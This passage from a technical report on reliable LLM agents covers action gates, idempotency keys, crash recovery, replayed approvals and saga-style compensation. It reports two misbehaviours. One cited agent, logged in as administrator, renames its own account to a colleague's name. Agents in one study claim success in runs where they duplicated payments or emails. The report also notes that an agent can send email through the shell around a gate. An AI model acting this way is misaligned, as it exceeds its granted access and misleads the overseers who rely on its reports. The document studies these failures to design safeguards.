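No gate can rule this out. *Beyond Memory* (2026) states more generally that no local protocol can combine an irreversible action and an unrelated remote system into one indivisible step. A local system can save a pending action along with the rest of its state, but it then has to deliver the action separately, with an identifier that lets the receiver ignore repeats.

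The risk of leaving a task partly done grows with the number of actions to release. If each release has a 1% chance of failing permanently, and the system stops at the first failure, a task with two releases ends partly done about 1% of the time. With ten releases, this happens about 9% of the time.

Atomix retries a limited number of times, then stops and records which actions were sent and which weren't, so a person can take over. According to Mohammadi and colleagues, only the services can remove the problem, by offering a way to reserve an action and confirm it later.

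An agent can make a partial failure less harmful by choosing the order in which it releases actions. It should usually send a payment before the confirmation email, because a missing confirmation does less harm than a false one. If the venue accepts reservations, the agent can reserve first, then pay, then write to the guests, and it can cancel the reservation if the payment fails. This leaves fewer steps that can't be undone, though the last ones can still fail.

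### When an action goes around the gate

An agent with access to a command line may be able to send an email without using the email tool. Atomix would not detect that email, because it controls only the calls that pass through its adapters. Cordon runs commands in a sandbox that blocks network access by default, and it rejects or flags tools that can't describe their effects. An outside service may still take actions that neither system can observe.

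A mistake in an adapter can open a gap too. Mohammadi and colleagues introduced errors on purpose, with 200 trials for each:

| Error | Result in 200 trials |
|---|---|
| The adapter lists too many resources | No violations, but less work can run in parallel |
| The adapter lists too few resources | 66 conflicting changes |
| The adapter gives the wrong effect class | 17 irreversible effects leaked |
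| The adapter has no way to undo an action | 35 effects left behind, with an alert |

Correct ordering also depends on the orchestrator raising frontiers at the right time. In tests, all 200 transactions committed in the wrong order when it raised a frontier too early, and all 200 waited when it never raised the frontier. Waiting is inconvenient but safe, so developers who are unsure should list extra resources and raise frontiers late.

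Many frameworks offer only coarse control over an agent's actions by default. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites an audit of three agent frameworks, all of which controlled which tools an agent could use, but none of which checked the values in each call by default. An agent with permission to make payments could therefore pay any amount to anyone.

### When the check approves a wrong email

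Holding an email gives a check time to run, but the check still has to detect the mistake. When Mohammadi and colleagues gave Atomix 22 invalid tasks, it committed all of them without a checking hook and none with one. However, the test was small and the researchers knew its rules in advance, which favoured the hook.

Real policies are harder to check. *Think Before You Act* (2026) describes JevAct, which combines fixed rules with a model that estimates whether an action follows the policy. If the action seems to break the policy, JevAct sends the reason to the agent, which can revise the action a limited number of times. Across eleven agents, JevAct consistently improved results on telecoms tasks and on a general test of tool use, but results on airline tasks were mixed. A check can make an agent perform worse if it blocks good actions or suggests bad revisions.

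Some errors break no policy, so a policy check can't catch them. When P emailed the figure that Q had taken from the wrong database, P followed its instructions and stayed within its permissions. Cordon's records would show where the figure came from, but somebody would still have to know that the source was wrong.

### Drafts, delays, approvals and card holds

A developer doesn't need Atomix or Cordon to hold a single email or payment. Simpler gates already exist, and they differ mainly in who or what releases the action:

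| Gate | What releases the action | Added wait | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | A person presses "send" | Until someone opens the draft | Work stops when nobody is available |
| Delayed sending | A timer | 5 to 30 seconds in Gmail | The email leaves unless someone objects |
| Human approval | A person answers a request | Seconds to hours per request | Frequent requests encourage careless answers |
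| Authorise then capture | A second instruction to the payment company | Typically up to 7 days for online card payments | It covers only some payments, and the hold expires |

Drafts give strong protection if the agent has permission to write emails but not send them. A person then sees the exact text and recipient before sending the email. A draft can go out of date while it waits, so that person also has to check that it is still accurate.

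Delayed sending is more convenient but protects much less. Gmail users can choose a cancellation period of 5, 10, 20 or 30 seconds (Google, *How to undo send in Gmail for up to 30 seconds*). After that, there is no other way to recall the message (University of Michigan, *Recall an Email with Undo Send*), so the feature only holds a message briefly before sending it.

Thirty seconds may be enough time to cancel an email if a person notices a wrong address while pressing "send", but it is rarely enough to catch an agent's mistakes. In the earlier example, somebody noticed Q's error 13 minutes after P's email left, so a 15-minute delay would have left time to cancel the email. An agent's own outbox can hold messages that long and, unlike a plain timer, run checks in the meantime.

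Human approval adds the most delay when the agent has to ask often. Waghmare and Sufi applied their classes to 1,209 recorded runs of harmless tasks and found 1,904 actions that would have needed approval, or about 1.6 per run. If a person took five minutes to answer each request, the average run would have taken about eight minutes longer. Only 119 of the 770 successful runs would have finished without a request.

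A policy that asked only about high-severity actions would have cut the requests to 1,087, but it would have caught only 9 of 29 actions that attackers had caused in other runs. The full policy caught all 29, but 11 of those catches depended on treating a visit to a web page as a possible leak, so the advantage of asking more often depends partly on how the developer classifies web access.

In Chen and colleagues' test, tasks took 31.4 seconds on average when Cordon asked for one approval per task and always received it, and 25.6 seconds without Cordon. A fixed rule gave the approvals, so waiting for a busy person would probably add much more time. But asking once, at the end, lets the person see all the held actions together. Each approval should cover one specific action and destination for a limited time, as Cordon requires, so that approving one email doesn't permit the next.

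Some payments support authorise-then-capture, in which the payment company first reserves the money on the customer's card and collects it only after a second instruction. The agent still finds out whether the card works, and the seller can cancel the reservation if the order falls through. Stripe's *Place a hold on a payment method* gives typical time limits of 7 days for online card payments and 2 days for payments in person. Some online payments qualify for up to 30 days, according to Stripe's *Place an extended hold on an online card payment*. The limit varies with the card network and transaction type, so Stripe advises developers to read the actual deadline from the payment's record.

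Seven days is plenty of time to check an order, but the customer can't spend the reserved money in the meantime. If the seller doesn't collect the money by then, the reservation expires and the agent needs a new one. The method suits an agent that works for the seller better than one that works for the buyer, because the seller decides when to collect.

Even this gate depends on its settings. WooCommerce's *Authorize and Capture Guide* for online shops warns that the software may collect payment automatically for orders placed through AI agents, even when the shop has chosen to collect later. If so, a shop owner who relies on that delay to review orders would not get to review the agents' orders before payment.

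## Resuming without sending or paying twice

After a gate releases a payment, the agent's software must send the payment request to the bank and record in stable storage that the bank has paid. The payment is in the bank's system and the record is in the agent's, so the software can't complete both in a single step, and it can crash between them.

The invoice agent described earlier paid first and failed before saving a record, so it paid again. If an agent instead records the payment first and crashes before paying, the restored agent finds the invoice marked as paid and the supplier gets nothing.

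Wu and colleagues tested both orders on 96 small workflows. They made each workflow fail between the action and the record, then resumed it from its latest checkpoint using the framework's own recovery feature. They counted a failure if recovery repeated an action that had already happened or skipped one that hadn't:

| Action | Workflows | Failures when acting first | Failures when recording first |
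|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | 30 | 28 | 29 |
| Message | 31 | 29 | 30 |
| Change to an outside resource | 35 | 33 | 34 |
| Total | 96 | 90 | 93 |

These figures show what happens after a crash in the gap, not how often such crashes occur. Suppose a company's agents make 10,000 payments, and each has a 0.1% chance of a crash in the gap. The company will make about ten payments twice if the software pays before recording the payment, or miss about ten if it records first.

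Whether repeating or skipping an action does less harm depends on the action. An unpaid supplier will usually complain, and the company can then pay. A customer who doesn't receive a safety warning won't know to ask for it, so sending the email twice is better than not sending it.

Durable execution engines have the same gap inside each step, because they store a step's result only after the step has finished.

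### Two generals and a bank

The Two Generals' Problem, a thought experiment from the 1970s, shows why sending more messages can't make both sides certain that they agree. Two generals must attack a city at the same time, but they can communicate only through messengers, whom the enemy may capture. The first general proposes a time but won't attack without knowing that the proposal arrived. The second sends a confirmation but can't be sure it arrived, and every further confirmation has the same problem.

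Suppose some fixed plan of messages did work. The sender of the last message to arrive can't tell whether it arrived, so the sender attacks either way. The receiver must therefore attack even without it, or one army would sometimes attack alone. This means the plan would work without that message. Repeating the argument removes every message, but generals who never communicate can't agree on a time.

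An agent whose payment request times out has a similar problem. It can't tell whether the request never reached the bank or the bank paid and its reply was lost.

Paying an invoice is easier than coordinating an attack, because the agent and the bank don't have to act at the same moment. The bank has to pay once, and the agent has to find out eventually. This works if the agent repeats its request until it gets an answer, and the bank recognises repeats and doesn't pay again. "Exactly once" then means the effect happens once, however many times the request arrives. Khan uses the term this way in his contract for resuming agents.

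The bank can close the gap on its side by saving the payment and the request's identifier in its own database in a single step. After a crash, it has either both or neither. But if it has to pass the payment on to another bank, the same gap opens between the two banks.

### Checking before trying again

A restored agent could ask the bank whether it has already paid. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested how well such checks work. The study used six simulated services, including billing and email, and kept a separate ledger of every effect. It covered nine recent models and 25,930 runs. The six strongest models duplicated actions at very different rates, depending on what had gone wrong:

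| What happened to the request | Runs with a duplicate |
|---|---|
| The service acted, but its reply was lost | 0.5% |
| The request was still on its way when the agent gave up waiting | 56% |
| The network delivered the request twice | 74% |

When only the reply was lost, the models usually checked, found the completed action and stopped. When the request was still on its way, the check found nothing, so they sent another request and both took effect. When the network delivered a request twice, the models saw no error and had no reason to check.

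Li proved that checking alone can't solve the problem of late requests. Suppose that in one case a payment request never reaches the bank, and in another it arrives two hours late. Until the late request arrives, every check gives the same answer in both cases. An agent that completes the task in the first case must eventually send the request again. If it does so within two hours, it will also send it again in the second case, and the bank will pay twice.

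Waiting before checking helps if the longest possible delay is short and known. When requests arrived 90 seconds late, software that waited 120 seconds got the right result in 99% of runs. When delays varied from 40 seconds to two hours, even waiting an hour gave the right result in only 84% of runs, and the average run took 50 minutes.

A lookup can also be out of date, because some services show a new email or post only after a delay. When a reply was lost and the agent checked before retrying, it created a duplicate in 13.4% of runs on these services, compared with 0.8% on services that showed changes at once. Agents did better with services that offered no lookup than with services that did, because they usually asked a person instead of trusting a misleading result.

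These agents knew that something they had just tried had timed out. A restored agent may have no record of trying and may not think to check, so the software around it has to start the check.

### How idempotency keys work

An idempotency key is a unique identifier that the sender attaches to a request and reuses for every retry, so that the receiver can recognise repeats. Li proved that retrying with the same key until the service answers makes an action happen exactly once, as long as the service carries out the request for each key at most once and returns the original result for repeats.

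The payment company Stripe works this way. According to Stripe's *Idempotent requests*, the first version of its API saves the response to the first request with a given key and returns it for every repeat. If a repeat has different details, such as another amount, Stripe returns an error instead of creating a second payment.

Stripe may delete an idempotency key once it is 24 hours old. After deleting it, Stripe treats a request with the same key as new. If an agent crashes on Friday and resumes on Monday, reusing the original key may no longer prevent a second payment.

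Stripe also saves some errors, so if the first request ended in a server error, repeats with the same key return that error. Before trying again with a new key, the software has to confirm that no payment went through. The second version of Stripe's API avoids some of these cases by trying to finish the failed work when it receives a retry.

*The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field* (Jena, Dalal and Tishkin, 2026) proposes a common format for sending idempotency keys to web services. It is still a working draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards. Under the draft, a service should return one error when a key is reused with different contents and another when a request is retried while the original is still running. The service must also publish its rules for when keys expire.

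For now, a developer has to check each service separately. Jena and colleagues report that PayPal has its own name for the key and that Square recommends putting it in the body of the request. Many actions accept no key. In Li's simulated services, which follow common industry practice, only two of the eleven actions that could create duplicates accepted a key. When Li added keys to all of them, the share of runs with a duplicate fell from 28% to 4%.

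### When a restored agent writes a new key

An idempotency key prevents a duplicate only if the retry carries the same key. Ordinary software resends a stored request, but Wang and colleagues point out that an agent's model generates the request again, so its content and form may change.

*ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a simulated bank that rejected repeated transfer identifiers. The agent made a transfer under an identifier it had generated. After a failure, the framework restored the agent to a checkpoint from before the transfer. In all ten trials, the agent generated a new identifier, so the bank paid twice. In ten trials without a restore, there were no duplicate payments.

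Ten trials with one model, Qwen3-32B, are too few to estimate how often this happens in practice. But even a much better model would almost certainly have written a different identifier, because the identifier was meant to be random and the restored agent no longer had the old one.

Li's results fit this explanation. Those agents could still see the key from their first attempt, and when they retried a late request that had included a key, they changed the key in only 2 of 434 cases. Both changes caused duplicates. Most of the other duplicates came from agents that had left the key off their first attempt.

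Calculating the key from the request avoids random identifiers but causes other problems. Mansoor, Phadke and Rana describe such a method in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026). Their key is a hash, a short code computed from the agent's name, the type of action, its contents and the period in which it happens. It can fail in three ways:

- If the model changes "Your order has shipped" to "Your order is on its way", the key changes and the customer gets both emails.
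- If each period lasts an hour, a request at 10:59 and its retry at 11:01 have different keys.
- If a company means to make two identical payments within the same hour, they have the same key and the service drops one.

A longer period catches more accidental repeats but also blocks more intended ones. You can't tell from a request's contents and time whether it is a retry, so the key has to come from a record of the decision to act.

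Zheng and colleagues also surveyed 12 agent frameworks and found at least 45 reports of related problems, with at least one in every framework. CrewAI users reported repeated emails, and users of n8n, a tool for automating workflows, reported repeated charges. Most are user reports rather than measurements, and some have causes other than a restore, so they show that the problem is widespread but not how often it occurs.

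### Approvals that become usable again

A rollback can also restore an approval that the agent has already used. Suppose a manager approves deleting one customer's data, and the agent deletes it. If the agent then rolls back to a checkpoint taken just after the approval, the approval will look unused.

Zheng and colleagues tested what happens when a restored agent presents such an approval again. A server that checked only whether the approval was genuine accepted it in both attempts, while a server that kept a list of used approvals rejected every attempt. Two attempts are a very small sample, but the result follows from what each server checks.

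The list of used approvals must not roll back when the agent, or the server that checks the list, rolls back. Zheng and colleagues cite a bug report about HashiCorp Vault, a system for storing passwords and other secrets, in which a single-use token reappeared after someone restored the server from a snapshot.

Cordon's rule that each approval covers one specific action also helps. If the manager's approval names one customer, the server can refuse to apply it to another customer, even if the record of the approval's use is missing.

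An approved action can also run more than once without a rollback. Khan had several processes resume the same paused LangGraph run at once, as could happen if two servers both picked up a manager's answer. LangGraph usually carried out the approved action once for each process. With two processes on separate machines, the action ran twice in all ten repetitions. Khan's fix makes each process claim the approval in shared storage before it runs anything, and only one claim can succeed. With the fix, the action ran once in each of ten repetitions.

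### Retrying or deciding again

People also restore agents because they want a different outcome. A user might return to a point before a hotel booking to choose another hotel. Blocking every action after a restore would prevent this, but allowing every action would lead to duplicate actions.

Zheng and colleagues propose a rule they call "replay or fork". Their design, ACRFence, records every irreversible tool call. After a restore, a small language model compares each new call with the recorded ones, ignoring details such as timestamps:

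- If the new call means the same thing, ACRFence returns the recorded result without acting again.
- If it differs, for instance in the recipient, ACRFence blocks it until someone explicitly starts a new branch of the run, called a fork.
- If it would reuse a spent approval, ACRFence warns the agent before it makes the call.

The researchers haven't built ACRFence, so nobody knows how often the comparison would be wrong. They acknowledge that the model could misjudge a call and that an attacker could deceive it.

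Even a perfect comparison would not always distinguish a repeated request from a new one. Suppose a restored agent asks to send $500 to Bob, exactly as before. It may be repeating a transfer it no longer remembers, or the user may want a second transfer. Khan proved that no software can handle both cases correctly if nothing in the request distinguishes them. The software has the same information in both cases, so any fixed rule gets one of them wrong. If it chooses at random, it will be wrong at least half the time in one of them.

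The request therefore needs a marker showing whether it is a retry or a new decision. The restore feature can add this marker by asking the user whether to continue the old run or start a new one. Unless the user chooses a new run, the software should treat an identical request as a retry.

Software also has to act on the new decision. Khan had LangGraph return to an approval request that had already received a "yes", and this time he answered "no". In all five releases he tested, LangGraph stored the "no" but continued as if the answer were still "yes". If a user goes back to cancel a payment this way, the agent could make it anyway.

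### A procedure for resuming

The following procedure combines these findings. The example is an agent that has to pay invoice 4471.

1. **Record the action and its key.** Before calling the bank, the software saves the recipient, the amount, the invoice number and a key, and marks the payment as "intended". It creates the key together with the record and replaces any key that the model supplies.
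2. **Send the request.** The software sends exactly what it has recorded.
3. **Record the result.** The software saves the bank's answer before the agent continues.
4. **After a restore, check unfinished actions.** The software asks the bank about every action that has no recorded result. If the bank has no record of the payment, the software sends the stored request again with the same key.
5. **Compare new requests with the records.** If the agent asks to pay invoice 4471 again with the same details, the software returns the recorded result. If the amount or recipient has changed, it stops and asks for a new decision, which gets its own approval, record and key.

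In Wu and colleagues' test, the error came from recording the action as complete before it was taken. A record marked "intended" avoids this error because it shows only that the action may have happened, and the recovery process then checks whether it did.

The procedure handles a crash at any point:

| When the crash happens | What recovery does |
|---|---|
| Before the software saves the record | The agent decides again, since nothing has left |
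| After the record, before the request leaves | The software sends the stored request |
| After the bank pays, before the software saves the result | The software finds the payment, or the bank recognises the key and returns the original result |
| After the software saves the result | The software returns the saved result |

The records have to be in stable storage and outside every checkpoint, because a rollback that erased them could cause the agent to send or pay twice. An outbox that already holds actions for release is a convenient place to keep the records.

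To match a new request with an old record, the software needs an identifier that stays the same after a restore, such as an invoice number, an order number or a fixed step in a workflow. If a task has no such identifier, the software can refuse similar actions until a person or a lookup has resolved the unfinished one.

Many email services don't accept keys. The software can put the record's identifier in each email and search the sent folder for it, but it may have to wait for the folder to update. If it still can't tell whether the email was sent, the developer or user has to decide whether a duplicate or a missing email would be worse. The software could resend a safety warning but ask a person before repeating a legal notice. It should also ask a person before repeating a payment if the key may have expired and the lookup is inconclusive.

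The software also shouldn't promise the model more than it can do. Li tested a safeguard that told models it would check before any identical retry. When requests were delayed, GPT-6 Sol asked a person for help in 3% of runs with the safeguard, down from 12% without it, and its duplicates rose from 50% to 71%. The model relied on the safeguard's check, which couldn't find requests that were still on their way.

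### What current documentation tells developers

Framework documentation gives conflicting answers about which work will run again. LangGraph and CrewAI promise not to repeat completed work, although both did so in Khan's tests. Two other frameworks are more cautious:

- LlamaIndex Workflows tells developers to expect repeats. If a step pauses for an answer, everything before the pause runs again, so developers should make it "safe to re-execute".
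- Google's Agent Development Kit warns that rewinding an agent can't undo its effects on outside systems.

LlamaIndex Workflows behaved as documented when Khan tested it. A developer who moves a payment workflow from one framework to another may therefore get different behaviour without warning.

The LlamaIndex advice is the safest of the four, but it leaves the hardest part to the developer. Zheng and colleagues point out that advice to make tool calls safe to retry usually assumes the retry will be identical. A developer who follows it by asking the model to supply a key can still get duplicates after a restore, because the model may supply a different key the second time.

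### Killing the process in the gap

Developers can test recovery directly, using a practice service instead of a real bank:

1. Start a task that performs one external action.
2. Pause the process just after the service acts and before the software saves the result.
3. Kill the process without giving it time to clean up.
4. Start a new process and resume the task in the usual way.
5. Count the effects in the service's own records.

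The count should be one. Two means that recovery repeated the action, and zero means that it skipped it.

To expose a duplicate, a test has to kill the process after the effect but before the framework saves its progress. If a crash has a 0.1% chance of falling in that gap, 100 ordinary test payments have only about a 10% chance of including such a crash. Khan controlled the timing by making the process wait at a chosen point until the test killed it. In one check, he killed a process before the effect, in the gap, and after the save. Only the kill in the gap led to a duplicate.

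The count of how many times an action happened must come from outside the agent. In an earlier test, CrewAI's restored state looked correct even though the action had happened twice. Agents' own reports are also unreliable. In Li's main experiment, agents reported success in 90% of the runs in which they had duplicated something.

A full test would also cover:

- a model that writes its request again after the restore;
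- a request that arrives late;
- an expired key;
- two processes that resume the same approval;
- a user who goes back and changes an answer.

Each case that involves a model needs repeated runs because the model's requests vary. If 30 runs produce no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 10%. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 clean runs. The tests also need repeating after a framework upgrade, because a result for one version may not hold for the next. Khan notes that two recovery faults appeared in one series of LangGraph releases and were gone by a later one.

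## Repairing an effect that has already left

Some mistakes will get past any gate. Once the customer has the wrong figure, returning P to an earlier checkpoint doesn't change what the customer knows. P can only compensate, which means taking a new action to offset the old one, such as sending a correction or a refund.

### Sagas

The standard repair method comes from databases. A database normally runs a transaction as one indivisible unit and locks the data it uses until it finishes. Locking the data this way works well for a transaction that takes milliseconds, but one that takes hours delays every other transaction that needs the same data. Long transactions also cause more deadlocks, in which transactions wait forever for each other's data. *SAGAS* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) cites an analysis which found that doubling the size of a transaction makes deadlocks 16 times as frequent.

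Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed splitting such a transaction into a chain of smaller ones, which they called a saga. Each step *T* becomes permanent as soon as it finishes and has a matching compensation *C*. The system guarantees one of two results:

- *T*₁, *T*₂, …, *Tₙ*, if every step succeeds;
- *T*₁, …, *Tⱼ*, *Cⱼ*, …, *C*₁, if the saga stops after step *j*.

For example, an agent that has booked a flight and a hotel but can't get a train would cancel the hotel and then the flight.

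A compensation reverses the saga's own change rather than restoring the old data. Suppose a flight has 100 reservations. A saga adds one, and other customers then add four, making 105. If the saga fails, its compensation has to subtract one, leaving 104. Restoring the saved value of 100 would also erase the other customers' four reservations.

Rollback restores the state from before the step, so everything that relied on the step has to be rolled back too. Compensation leaves the step in the history and lets others keep what they did in the meantime. If someone saw a full flight and booked with another airline, later cancelling a seat on the full flight doesn't change that booking. Compensation therefore avoids the domino effect, but it can leave behind work based on a mistake. In the sales proposal example, agent A could publish the correct price without rolling anyone back, but B, C and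 D would still have to learn of the change and correct their own work.

A saga can save its progress at certain points, so that after a failure it compensates only for the steps since the latest one and continues from there. If several processes run parts of a saga in parallel, their saved points may not match, and restarting one can force others to restart. Garcia-Molina and Salem recognised this as the problem Randell had analysed. If every step will eventually succeed when retried, the saga can keep going and needs no compensations.

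After a crash, an ordinary database can undo unfinished work from its log alone. A saga also needs the code for each compensation and its inputs, so the system has to keep both in stable storage. To cancel a hotel booking, an agent would need at least the reservation number and the cancellation deadline.

A compensation can also fail. If it contains a bug, running it again will probably produce the same error, and the saga can neither finish nor be cancelled. Garcia-Molina and Salem suggest keeping a second version, written differently, or asking a programmer to fix the first. The saga holds no locks while it waits, so the repair doesn't delay other transactions.

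Some actions, such as firing a missile, have no adequate compensation. After sending a letter, the sender can send a second one explaining the problem. After sending a cheque, the sender can ask the bank to stop the payment, which works only if the bank hasn't already paid it.

### An email store with an undo function

Brown and Patterson (2003), in *Undo for Operators*, built a mail server whose operators could undo mistakes even after users had seen the results. Suppose an operator sets up a spam filter incorrectly on Monday and notices on Wednesday. Restoring Monday's backup would remove the bad filter but also lose two days of mail. Their system takes three steps instead:

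1. **Rewind.** It restores the whole server, including the operating system, to a point before the mistake.
2. **Repair.** The operator fixes the filter or makes any other change.
3. **Replay.** The system repeats what users and senders did after that point, this time on the repaired server.

To make this possible, a separate program between the server and its users records every request before the server handles it. It records what the user wanted, such as deleting a particular message, not how the faulty server did it. Each message has a permanent identifier, so the request still refers to the same message after the repair.

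Replay in message logging has to match the original run, but replay after a repair should turn out differently because the operator has fixed something. The difference is a problem only when the new result contradicts something a user has already seen. For example, a corrected filter might remove a message the user has read.

The system keeps a short code for everything it showed each user and compares it with the result of the replay. It ignores changes that nobody saw, messages that newly appear and differences in order. If a message or folder that a user had seen is missing or altered, the system puts a note in the user's mailbox to apologise, describe the change and explain why it was necessary. Brown and Patterson expected users to accept this because virus filters already replaced messages with similar notes.

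Users may also have acted on what they saw. If a user deleted a message after reading it and the replay changes its text, they may no longer want it deleted. The system cancels the deletion, tells the user and lets them decide. If a request originally failed, the system doesn't retry it during replay, because the user has probably found another solution.

When the server wrongly rejects mail, the system immediately sends the sender a notice that delivery has failed but that it will keep trying. It delays the final failure notice, typically by four hours. If the operator fixes the server in that time, replay delivers the message. Once the final notice has gone out, replay no longer delivers the message, because the sender may already have reacted to the notice.

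Brown and Patterson measured the overhead with 10,000 simulated users at peak load:

- **Delay:** the median session for reading mail took about half a second longer.
- **Storage:** the log needed an estimated 0.45 gigabytes a day per 1,000 users. A 120-gigabyte disk could hold three weeks of records for all 10,000.
- **Rewind:** returning to an earlier point took nearly ten minutes. A faster method took eight seconds, but the operator couldn't reverse it.
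- **Replay:** the system repeated requests 1.3 times as fast as they had arrived at the busiest time, so an hour of peak traffic would take about 46 minutes.

The storage estimate leaves out useless data that a software bug added to the log. During an undo, new mail waits and users can read their mailboxes but not change them. The experiment measured only the system itself, and Brown and Patterson left tests with human operators for later.

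The system can repair only the mailboxes on its own server. Brown and Patterson said they didn't intend to tackle unsending email on the internet.

An agent's operator could still use their method of comparing old and new results. After discovering that Q chose the wrong database, the operator would return P and Q to earlier checkpoints, correct the instructions and run the task again with outgoing messages held. P would send the customer a correction only if the figure in the new email differed from the one in the old email. The comparison should cover the facts in the emails, because a model will often word the same answer differently.

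### Payments, emails and posts

What an agent can repair depends on the kind of effect and how quickly someone notices the error.

**Payments.** If a seller has only reserved money on a customer's card, it can cancel the reservation, often called voiding the payment. Once it has collected the money, it has to issue a refund, which is a new payment in the opposite direction.

An agent working for the buyer has less control, because only the seller can issue a refund. If the seller refuses, the buyer can ask the bank that issued the card to reverse the charge. The seller can contest the request, and the deadlines depend on the card network and the reason for the complaint. With many bank transfers, the sender may only be able to ask for the money back once it has arrived. If the invoice agent has paid a supplier twice by transfer, the simplest repair may be to ask the supplier to deduct the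 extra payment from the next invoice.

**Emails.** The usual way to repair a mistaken email is to send a correction. Gmail's "undo send" only delays a message, so it doesn't help once the message has left. Some workplace mail systems can remove a message from colleagues' mailboxes, but they generally can't reach mailboxes elsewhere. The correction should identify the wrong statement and give the right one, because a recipient who gets two conflicting emails may not know which to trust. If the recipient forwarded the original, the correction may not reach everyone who read it.

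Deleting a post stops new visitors from seeing the original, but screenshots, archives and quotations may remain, and another agent may have copied the text into its memory. Deletion makes sense when a post reveals private information. If the post is merely wrong, a visible correction is often better, because people who read the original can learn about the mistake.

| Effect | Repair | What it restores | What it can't restore |
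|---|---|---|---|
| Money reserved on a card | Cancel the reservation | The customer's access to the money | Purchases the customer couldn't make meanwhile |
| Card payment | Refund, or a successful dispute | The amount paid | Time without the money, and possibly fees |
| Bank transfer | Request for its return | The amount, if the recipient agrees | The money, if the recipient refuses |
| Email | Correction | Accurate information for those who read it | Secrecy, or decisions already made |
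| Public post | Deletion or a correction | What later visitors see | Copies, and readers who never return |

Every repair in the table is also an external action, so it carries the same risks. If a refund request times out, the agent may refund the customer twice. An unchecked correction may contain another error. The software should give each repair its own record and, where the service allows it, its own idempotency key. It may also need to hold the repair until it has been checked.

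### Agent systems that undo their actions

An agent can compensate only for an effect that it recognises as a mistake. Wang and colleagues describe an agent at a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where to find some code. The agent, logged in to the company chat as an administrator, renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent the question to a different colleague and waited for 81 turns, until the run ended.

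The agent could easily have repaired both effects by changing the name back and telling the colleague to ignore the message. It did neither, because it still believed it had asked the right person. Restoring the agent to an earlier checkpoint would have left the renamed account in place.

Early work on agents relied on people to notice such problems. *GoEX* (2024) proposed letting an agent act first and having the user then check the result. The software would offer an undo function and limit the damage an action could cause.

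*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applies sagas to teams of agents. The system records each action, the reasons for it, the actions that depend on it and how to reverse it. In the paper's travel example, it books a flight to Berlin, a hotel, a train to Cologne, a second hotel and a flight home. If a booking fails, SagaLLM cancels the earlier ones in reverse order and replans the affected part of the trip. Separate agents check the plans, and each is given only a short context so that it is less likely to overlook a requirement.

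The evidence for SagaLLM's compensations is weak. Chang and Geng tested the system on four scheduling problems about a family dinner and a wedding, none of which included a booking to cancel. They describe individual schedules and give no success rates. They also write that only SagaLLM handled a sudden traffic delay correctly, although they judged a plan from GPT-o1, an ordinary model, feasible.

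Their tests are more useful as a warning about models that plan their own repairs. In the wedding problem, a driver called Pat had reached the airport by 12:40. After a traffic alert at 1:00, DeepSeek R1 wrote a new plan in which Pat was still at the wedding venue and left for the airport at 1:05. A compensation based on such a plan might try to cancel an action that never happened, or fail to cancel one that did. The tests took place in March 2025, and newer models would probably solve these problems more reliably. But an agent that has just rolled back may have lost its record of recent actions, which a better model can't replace.

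STRATUS, an agent system for repairing cloud services, keeps such a record outside the model. As Kang and colleagues describe it, the system saves a checkpoint before each group of changes and lists the actions taken. It decides whether to keep the changes by measuring how severe the problem is. If it rejects them, a separate undo agent reverses them. This approach suits settings and services that the system controls, but an undo agent can't reverse a customer's decision to leave during an outage.

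*Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of research on cloud reliability, lists this kind of rollback among the recommended practices for agent applications. It also found that the evidence for these practices comes mainly from code repositories and test systems, and that only one study looked at agent applications in production.

Sun, Wang and Li (2026), in *Agentic Transaction*, combine holding with compensation. In their definition, an agent's effects become visible only after the system has checked them, and if the check fails, the system rolls back or compensates for whatever it can. They tested the idea on data analysis, where the software can discard a failed step before anyone uses it. Their agent performed 10.6% better than the best existing agents, but the result is weak evidence about repairing a payment or an email.

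Research on recovery is scarce more generally. Of the 435 works that Ding and colleagues reviewed, only 27, or about 6%, offered any way to roll back decisions affected by an agent's stored state. None of the 435 reported how often recovery succeeded after the state had become corrupted, or what resources it required. Ding and colleagues call their counts estimates because they didn't cover every publication. However, many of their searches targeted rollback and related subjects, so the low number probably isn't due to insufficient searching.

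### Choosing between holding and compensating

Unlike holding, compensation lets the agent get real answers from hotels, banks and suppliers as it works, and nobody has to wait for the whole task to finish. But people outside see mistakes before the agent can correct them. In the Atomix tests, compensation alone let the invalid email out in 400 of 500 trials.

Kang and colleagues tested POLAR, which blocks actions that an agent couldn't undo, on customer-service tasks. They also tested an adapted version of SagaLLM's compensations. Compensation improved the average task score in 7 of the 18 combinations of model and subject, and blocking improved it in 8. Blocking scored higher than compensation in 12 of the 18, but many of the differences were too small to mean much, and the scores don't measure prevented harm.

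A simple calculation can help with the choice. Let *p* be the chance that an action is wrong, *q* the chance that a check would catch the error, and *h* the total cost of the error if it gets out, including the repair. Let *d* be the cost of checking and waiting. Holding the action is worthwhile if:

*p* × *q* × *h* > *d*

Suppose a check costs $1 and catches 80% of errors. If 2% of an agent's meeting invitations have the wrong time, and each mistake costs $5 to sort out, checking an invitation saves only 8 cents on average. The agent should send invitations at once and correct the wrong ones. If one in 1,000 emails with medical records goes to the wrong person, and each mistake costs $10,000, checking an email saves $8 on average, so the agent should hold these emails until they are checked. These numbers are illustrative, and *h* is often hard to estimate. It also tends to grow the longer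 an error goes unnoticed, so holding makes more sense when errors are likely to stay hidden.

A task can use both methods, as in the Atomix holiday booking, where the reservations went ahead at once and only the email was delayed. Brown and Patterson's failure notices suggest another compromise. The agent could immediately tell the customer that it has received the request and will confirm the booking within four hours. This keeps the customer informed and gives the agent time to fix a mistake before the customer relies on the result.

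### When a model writes the compensation

Compensation works only if the offsetting action is correct, and a model can easily write one that looks right but isn't. For the flight with 100 reservations, a model might write code that sets the number back to 100. The code would pass a test in which nobody else used the system, but in real use it would erase bookings that other customers had made in the meantime.

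The software by Kang and colleagues ignores any reversal drafted by a model until someone approves it. It also lowers an action's reversibility score according to what would be lost by reversing it, such as a cancellation fee.

People should therefore write or review the compensations for common tools in advance. When the agent acts, the software can store the matching compensation with the details it needs, such as a booking number. If an action has no approved compensation, the software should treat it as irreversible and hold it.

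A useful test is to let other work happen between the action and its compensation. For the flight, the tester would make a booking, add four for other customers, and then run the compensation. The system should show 104 reservations, and the four other customers should still have their seats.
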